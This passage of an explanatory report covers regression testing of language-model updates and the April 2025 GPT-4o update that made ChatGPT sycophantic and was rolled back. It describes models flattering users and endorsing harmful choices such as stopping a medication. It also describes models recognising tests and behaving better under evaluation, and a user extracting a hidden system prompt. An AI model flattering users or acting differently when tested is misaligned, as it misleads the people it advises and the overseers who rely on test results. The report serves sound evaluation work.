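Developers therefore rely mainly on regression testing. They run the same prompts on both versions, with the same settings and the same grader, and look for anything that has got worse. An average score is a poor summary of the results, because new failures and repairs can cancel out. Suppose each version answers 1,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
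|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

Suppose the old and new versions of a model both score 90% on a 1,000-question test, but the new one fails 50 questions that the old one answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026) study these "negative flips" in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, here 50 out of 900, or 5.6%. If those 50 questions all concern drug doses, the update may be dangerous for a hospital even though the overall score is the same.

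Sheng and Lu examined six updates to small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 percentage points, but every new version got some questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly. In one programming test, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, depending on the update, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those.

They then looked for a way to predict the flips from signals such as the new model's confidence, but none worked across all tasks and updates. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model gave a clear net benefit in only one of the three cases they highlight, because doing so lost some of the new model's improvements. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may differ for the largest ones, but developers don't yet have a good reason to test only the questions that look risky.

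### How many responses a test needs

A test that finds "no significant difference" may simply have been too small. A non-inferiority test avoids this mistake because the developer has to show that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin. If both versions have the same true failure rate *p*, the number of responses needed from each is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

The margin is *m*. The value of z₁ depends on how often the developer is willing to pass an update that is worse by the full margin, and z₂ on how often it wants to pass one that is just as good as the old version.

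Suppose the old model endorses a user's false claim in 2% of cases and the margin is 1 percentage point. z₁ is 1.96 for a 2.5% chance of passing a bad update, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing a good one (the test's power).

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 3,100

The new version passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase in failure rate is below 1 percentage point. If the old version fails 62 times in 3,100 responses, the new one can fail at most 70 times, also out of 3,100.

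The number rises quickly if the developer wants more precision or the update is slightly worse:

| Situation | Responses per version |
|---|---|
| 1-point margin, versions equally good | 3,100 |
| The same, with 95% power | 5,100 |
| Half-point margin, versions equally good | 12,300 |
| 1-point margin, new version really half a point worse | 13,800 |

If a test has 80% power, one in five updates that are as good as the old model will fail it. Such an update has a 33% chance of passing five independent tests of this kind. Collecting more responses is a better way to raise that chance than widening the margins.

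Testing many candidates makes it more likely that a worse model will pass by chance. If a developer tests 20 candidates that are each a full point worse than the old model, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The developer should therefore test the chosen candidate again on fresh prompts before release.

### Paired prompts and repeated answers

The formula assumes that the two sets of responses are independent. If both versions answer the same prompts, the developer can ignore the prompts on which they both pass or both fail, and the required number of prompts becomes

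n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / m²

where *d* is the share of prompts on which exactly one version fails. If each version fails on 2% of prompts and half of those failures are on the same prompts, *d* is 2%. The developer then needs about 1,570 prompts, roughly half as many as before. Pairing helps less when the versions fail on different prompts, and the developer won't know how much they overlap until it has run some of the test.

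Asking the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking different ones. Suppose a developer collects 3,100 responses by asking 310 questions ten times each. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.3, these are worth only about 840 independent responses, because

3,100 / [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3] ≈ 840

Asking each question several times helps show which answers have really changed, since a single new failure may be chance. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a method from clinical psychology that tests whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. It divides the change in each question's success rate by the standard error of that change, and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96.

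For example, if a model's success on a question falls from nine out of ten attempts to five, the ratio of the change to its standard error is about 2.2. A fall from nine to seven gives about 1.2, which could easily be chance. These ratios are rough with so few attempts. Even a perfect test with a threshold of 1.96 would flag about 50 of 1,000 unchanged questions by chance, so a developer should rerun the flagged questions before attributing the changes to the update.

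### Failures too rare to count

A developer may see none of the most serious failures in either version. Zero failures in *n* independent trials means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 30,000 trials, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. A service that handles 10 million similar conversations a day could then produce 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

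Testers can find rare failures faster by choosing difficult prompts or deliberately trying to make the model fail, but the resulting failure rate doesn't reflect how often the model fails in ordinary use. The developer can still compare the two versions on the difficult prompts, as long as it didn't select those prompts only because the old version had failed on them. That selection would make the new version look better than it is.

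### Testing for sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, needs its own tests. Domingues and colleagues include it among eight behaviours in their benchmark, EMERGE, which has about 400 items for each. EMERGE compares the model's answer with a known correct one, and two other language models act as judges. The score for a behaviour is the increase in its rate as a share of the largest increase possible:

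Δ = (r_new − r_old) / (1 − r_old)

For example, if sycophantic answers rise from 10% to 55%, Δ is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. The sycophancy score, averaged over the 13 datasets, ranged from almost zero to 0.44 across models.

A general misalignment score is a poor substitute for this measurement. Scores on the original eight questions accounted for only 43% of the variation in sycophancy across the 104 updated models. Two models with identical scores on those questions usually differed substantially on at least one of the eight behaviours. Training on sycophantic answers also made other behaviours worse, so a developer that finds increased sycophancy should check whether other behaviours have worsened too.

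These tests work best when there is a correct answer. When there is none, as with a plan to quit a job, a developer can still test for flattery by presenting the same plan as the user's own and as a stranger's. Suppose the old version approves 40% of strangers' plans and 46% of users' own, and the new version approves 42% and 60%. The gap between users and strangers has grown from 6 points to 18, which is good evidence of flattery even if nobody agrees on which plans are sensible. The test set should also include cases where the user is right, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score.

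The judges are another source of error. Schreiber and Goldstein had two language models score the same 100 responses and found only moderate agreement. Domingues and colleagues checked their judges against a single human annotator. Developers should keep the same judge, or rescore the old version's answers whenever they change judges, so they don't mistake a change in the judge for a change in the model. EMERGE also doesn't yet cover long conversations, in which a model may gradually give in to a persistent user.

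### Models that recognise tests

An update can improve a model's test scores just by making it better at recognising tests. Suppose both versions of a model flatter users in 10% of real conversations but never when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 20% of tests, it will appear to flatter users 8% of the time. If the new version recognises 60%, its measured rate will fall to 4%, even though it still flatters real users 10% of the time.

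The two versions may differ in how often they recognise that they are being tested, so running the same prompts on both does not ensure a fair comparison. Prompts based on real conversations, used with permission and stripped of personal details, should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. Developers can also look for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The most useful check is to release the update to a small group and compare its behaviour there with its test results. If flattery, for example, is much more common in use than in testing, the developer shouldn't trust the test, however many responses it included.

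### Which old evidence still counts

Repeating every test after every update would be expensive, so developers need a way to decide which results they can keep. A safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, can help. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims.

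Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses at least 98% of requests for help with weapons. Its evidence is a set of responses from one snapshot, and its argument is that the test requests resemble real ones. After an update, the results are still true of the old snapshot, but the developer needs a further argument that they apply to the new one. If it can't make that argument convincingly, it should repeat the test.

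As an illustration, a developer might treat its evidence like this after a post-training refresh:

| Evidence from the old version | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the base model's training text | Keep | The base model is the same |
| Tests of an unchanged classifier that screens requests | Keep, if users' requests are similar | The classifier sees the same kind of input |
| Tests of an unchanged classifier that screens answers | Repeat | The new model may word harmful answers differently |
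| Refusal and sycophancy tests | Repeat | Post-training can change both |
| Dangerous-capability results far below the threshold | Keep, if a shorter test finds no material gain | A small error would not change the conclusion |
| Dangerous-capability results near the threshold | Repeat in full | A small gain could cross it |

The developer should link each result to the full baseline configuration that produced it, so that when one part changes, the developer can find every claim that depends on that part. Otherwise the developer can end up relying on evidence about a design that has since changed, as Boeing did with its failure analysis of MCAS.

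Lee and colleagues note that many safety arguments for AI compare a system with an existing one that nobody formally certified. Such arguments have the same weakness as a chain of medical devices that leads back to an untested one.

Companies that build products on someone else's model need a pinned snapshot, or their safety case may describe a model they no longer use. When the supplier retires that snapshot, the companies should rerun their own tests on the replacement before switching.

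## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, from testing to rollback

OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite the doubts of its expert testers, and began removing it three days after the rollout finished. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and, according to OpenAI, also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and many asked it for deeply personal advice.

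Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own posts and from the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### What was in the update

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. The one they chose, known inside the company as HH, changed how the model used people's feedback, its memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

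This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding a new signal can have this effect even if the primary signal's weight stays the same. For example, if the primary signal has a weight of 1 and all the other signals together have a weight of 0.5, the primary signal makes up two-thirds of the total. Adding user feedback with a weight of 0.5 reduces that share to half.

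Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not explain how fresher data might have contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not report any test that removed the changes one at a time. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The evidence is therefore stronger for the role of user feedback than for the other two changes.

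### What the checks showed

OpenAI narrowed the candidates to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then tried those on some of its users.

| Check | Result for HH |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
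| Hands-on "vibe check" by experts | It felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | None in the launch process |

OpenAI's pre-launch testing lacked a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company did not yet use their work in launch decisions.

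Accounts differ on how clearly the experts warned OpenAI about sycophancy. The company wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag it and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

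Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but nobody entered it in the formal test results. OpenAI could have avoided this ambiguity by requiring testers to write down their objections and the person approving the launch to answer them.

### Why launching seemed reasonable

The update had good test results, but a few experts felt uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

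OpenAI had reasonable grounds for launching the update. The experts could not point to a failed test, and their taste might have differed from that of most users, since people who have spent years shaping a chatbot's tone may dislike any change to it. If their intuition always overruled the test results, OpenAI might have blocked some good updates, and this one was also expected to improve problem-solving in science and mathematics. User preference had been enough for an earlier update. In August 2024, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, while admitting that it could not say exactly how the answers differed.

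The trouble was that the A/B test could not distinguish a better model from a more flattering one. It measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A good result was therefore not independent evidence that the training had worked. Later research supports this objection. In a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026, 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers, which also left them more convinced that they were right, according to Tom’s Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*

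The finding that people returned more often was also ambiguous. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since people who are struggling might turn to the chatbot more, but the result was a good reason not to treat extra usage as proof of a better product.

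A made-up example shows how experts' vague unease could be better evidence than an A/B test. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and 80% of updates win their A/B test whether they are sycophantic or not. A win then leaves the probability that an update is seriously sycophantic at 10%. Suppose also that experts feel uneasy about 70% of sycophantic updates but only 20% of the others. If they feel uneasy about an update, that probability rises to 28%.

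That justifies delaying an update, though it might not justify abandoning it. OpenAI could have kept HH in its small trial while the experts turned their unease into test questions. After the launch, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Experts could have written a few hundred questions like that within days and compared the old and new versions' answers.

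### From rollout to rollback, day by day

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI began sending the update to users.
- Friday, April 25: It completed the rollout. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". In its release notes, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive.
- Saturday, April 26: Users complained about the flattery while OpenAI monitored feedback and early usage.
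- Sunday, April 27: OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it edited the system prompt.
- Monday, April 28: Staff met in an improvised war room in San Francisco, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version.
- Tuesday, April 29: Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The company published its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

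Altman had conceded early on that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, as The Decoder reported when the update came out.

OpenAI did not publish the edited prompt, but a user known for extracting hidden instructions obtained the old and new wording. OpenAI had originally instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", but changed the prompt to tell it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Willison (2025) attributed the sycophancy to the old prompt. OpenAI later blamed training. It had replaced the whole model a day after editing the prompt, which suggests that better instructions were not enough.

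The edit was still a sensible first step. It reached users much sooner than the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. But the company published no measurement of how well the edit worked.

### What made reversal possible

OpenAI could reverse the update because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the previous version. If it had released the updated model's weights for anyone to download, it could not have stopped people from using them.

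The release had too few stages, however. OpenAI went from a small trial to all its users in about two days, and did most of its monitoring after that. If it had stopped at 5% of users over the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have had the update, which is plenty to generate complaints, and the other 475 million would have kept the old version. Pausing like this would delay good updates by a few days, which seems a minor drawback.

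The rollback restored the March 27 update, known internally as GG. Crouse (2025), in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, had reported on April 22 that this update made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Altman later wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

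The rollback removed the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o but left hundreds of millions of people with one that was still sycophantic, though less so. Comparing HH with GG would also have understated how sycophantic GPT-4o had become since its launch, so OpenAI needed an older snapshot as a second baseline.

### What the rollback could not undo

Restoring the old model did not change the advice people had already received. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). The update had also changed when GPT-4o saved memories about users. OpenAI did not say in either of its posts whether it had removed memories saved while HH was in use.

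More serious allegations concern ChatGPT over a longer period. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI for wrongful death. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH came out.

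By October 2026 people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. That month eight US states also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and reinforces delusions, and that the company misled people about its safety. No court has established these allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). In its complaint, Arizona calls the chatbot "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*.

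These reports do not link the alleged harms to the few days when HH was in use. If the allegations are true, even an instant rollback of HH would probably have prevented few of the harms, because OpenAI kept using other sycophantic versions of GPT-4o.

Removing a model also becomes harder once people are attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that many users were very unhappy. Some said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought the model back, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

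### Which rules would have required a review?

OpenAI did review the update, but another set of rules might have required a fuller review or an independent one. Of the rules compared below, only OpenAI's own framework covered GPT-4o at the time, so the rest of the comparison is hypothetical.

| Rule | Would it have required a fuller or outside review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Yes, of the change and every area it affected; uncertain whether under the latest standards | The base model was the same, but a new reward signal might count as a change in the principles of construction |
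| Medical devices | Probably | The changes could have significantly affected safety |
| Drugs | Yes, before release | A new reward signal alters the process that makes the whole product, and the strictest tier applies to linked changes |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Almost certainly not | The update had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or self-improvement |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Uncertain | More than six months of improvements might have accumulated, depending on which model last had a full assessment |
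| Google's and Anthropic's 2026 policies | Probably not | They depend mainly on gains in capability |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | No for ChatGPT itself; uncertain for a hiring or medical product built on GPT-4o | A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system |
| EU one-third compute rule | No | It does not apply to the original developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if GPT-4o counted as a model with systemic risk | Changes in behaviour count, but the developer judges whether they are material |
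| California's SB 53 | Uncertain | Each developer chooses its own test for a substantial modification |

The drug rules give the clearest answer. They would also have helped with the choice of tests, because under them a drug company cannot rely on its usual tests alone. OpenAI had started rewarding its model for users' approval, so the obvious additional test was whether the model now sought approval too much, a risk that a researcher had described in 2021.

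Under the device rules, OpenAI might have avoided an outside review. It expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it could have written an internal letter explaining why no new clearance was needed. If it had filed for clearance, it could have compared HH with GG, which was already sycophantic.

The most useful step in aviation certification comes before the tests, when the manufacturer proposes how to show compliance with each rule. OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it. If staff had matched every rule in the Model Spec with a test, they would have noticed the missing one before training HH.

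The update did not trigger a full assessment under OpenAI's framework because the framework covers a different kind of harm. Even if it had, experts would have tested whether GPT-4o could help someone build a weapon, and they would probably have learned nothing about flattery. The EU's Code covers behaviour, but a company that honestly considers a change subtle may not call it "material". OpenAI learned how large this change was only after launch.

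### OpenAI's promises and its later updates

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing;
- offer an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches, so that interested users could give direct feedback;
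- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has partly kept its promise about announcements. In May 2025 it published a note about a small edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, meant to make image generation more reliable. But in January 2026 it reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking, and accidentally lowered a setting for longer thinking too. The release notes have no separate entry for the day of the changes, and OpenAI described both in an entry dated February 4, when it corrected the mistake.

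Several notes on 2026 updates list improvements and no drawbacks. For example, OpenAI described a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant only as improving the tone of follow-ups and reducing teaser-style phrases. Larger updates now get more documentation. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an August update, which also received a system card. In that card, OpenAI classified the new versions under its safety framework and tested them at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use them that way. Later that month, the main release notes still had no entry for the update.

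The release notes up to August 2026 also do not mention an opt-in alpha phase. OpenAI had promised one only "in some cases" and may have run one without announcing it in the notes.

Monitoring after release seems to have improved quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers. This time OpenAI's own automated monitoring detected a problem, an increase in content flags, that the tests before release had evidently missed.

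OpenAI also worked on behaviour directly. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted, but the company published it 24 days after deploying the update. OpenAI also says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Digital Trends reports that Transluce, an independent nonprofit lab, found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

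The commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, that same October, the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model was not connecting with users and the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

An update on October 29, 2026 put the promise about blocking launches to a harder test. OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for free ChatGPT users and those on the cheaper Go plan, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The main model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. Infobae reports these results from the safety document that came with the update:

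| Measure | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in the health test, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, a set of health questions | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version also made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. The drop on the mental health test is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error for the new version is about 0.97 points, and if the old version's was similar, the drop is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference.

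OpenAI released the update anyway. It had promised only to consider hallucination as a reason to block a launch, and less flattery may be worth some loss of accuracy. But outsiders can't easily judge that trade-off, because OpenAI's announcement gave no comparative results for flattery, and the factual error rates appear only in a chart, without exact figures. Users who read only the short release note, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces, would have learned that answers were more concise and less flattering, but not that they were more often wrong.
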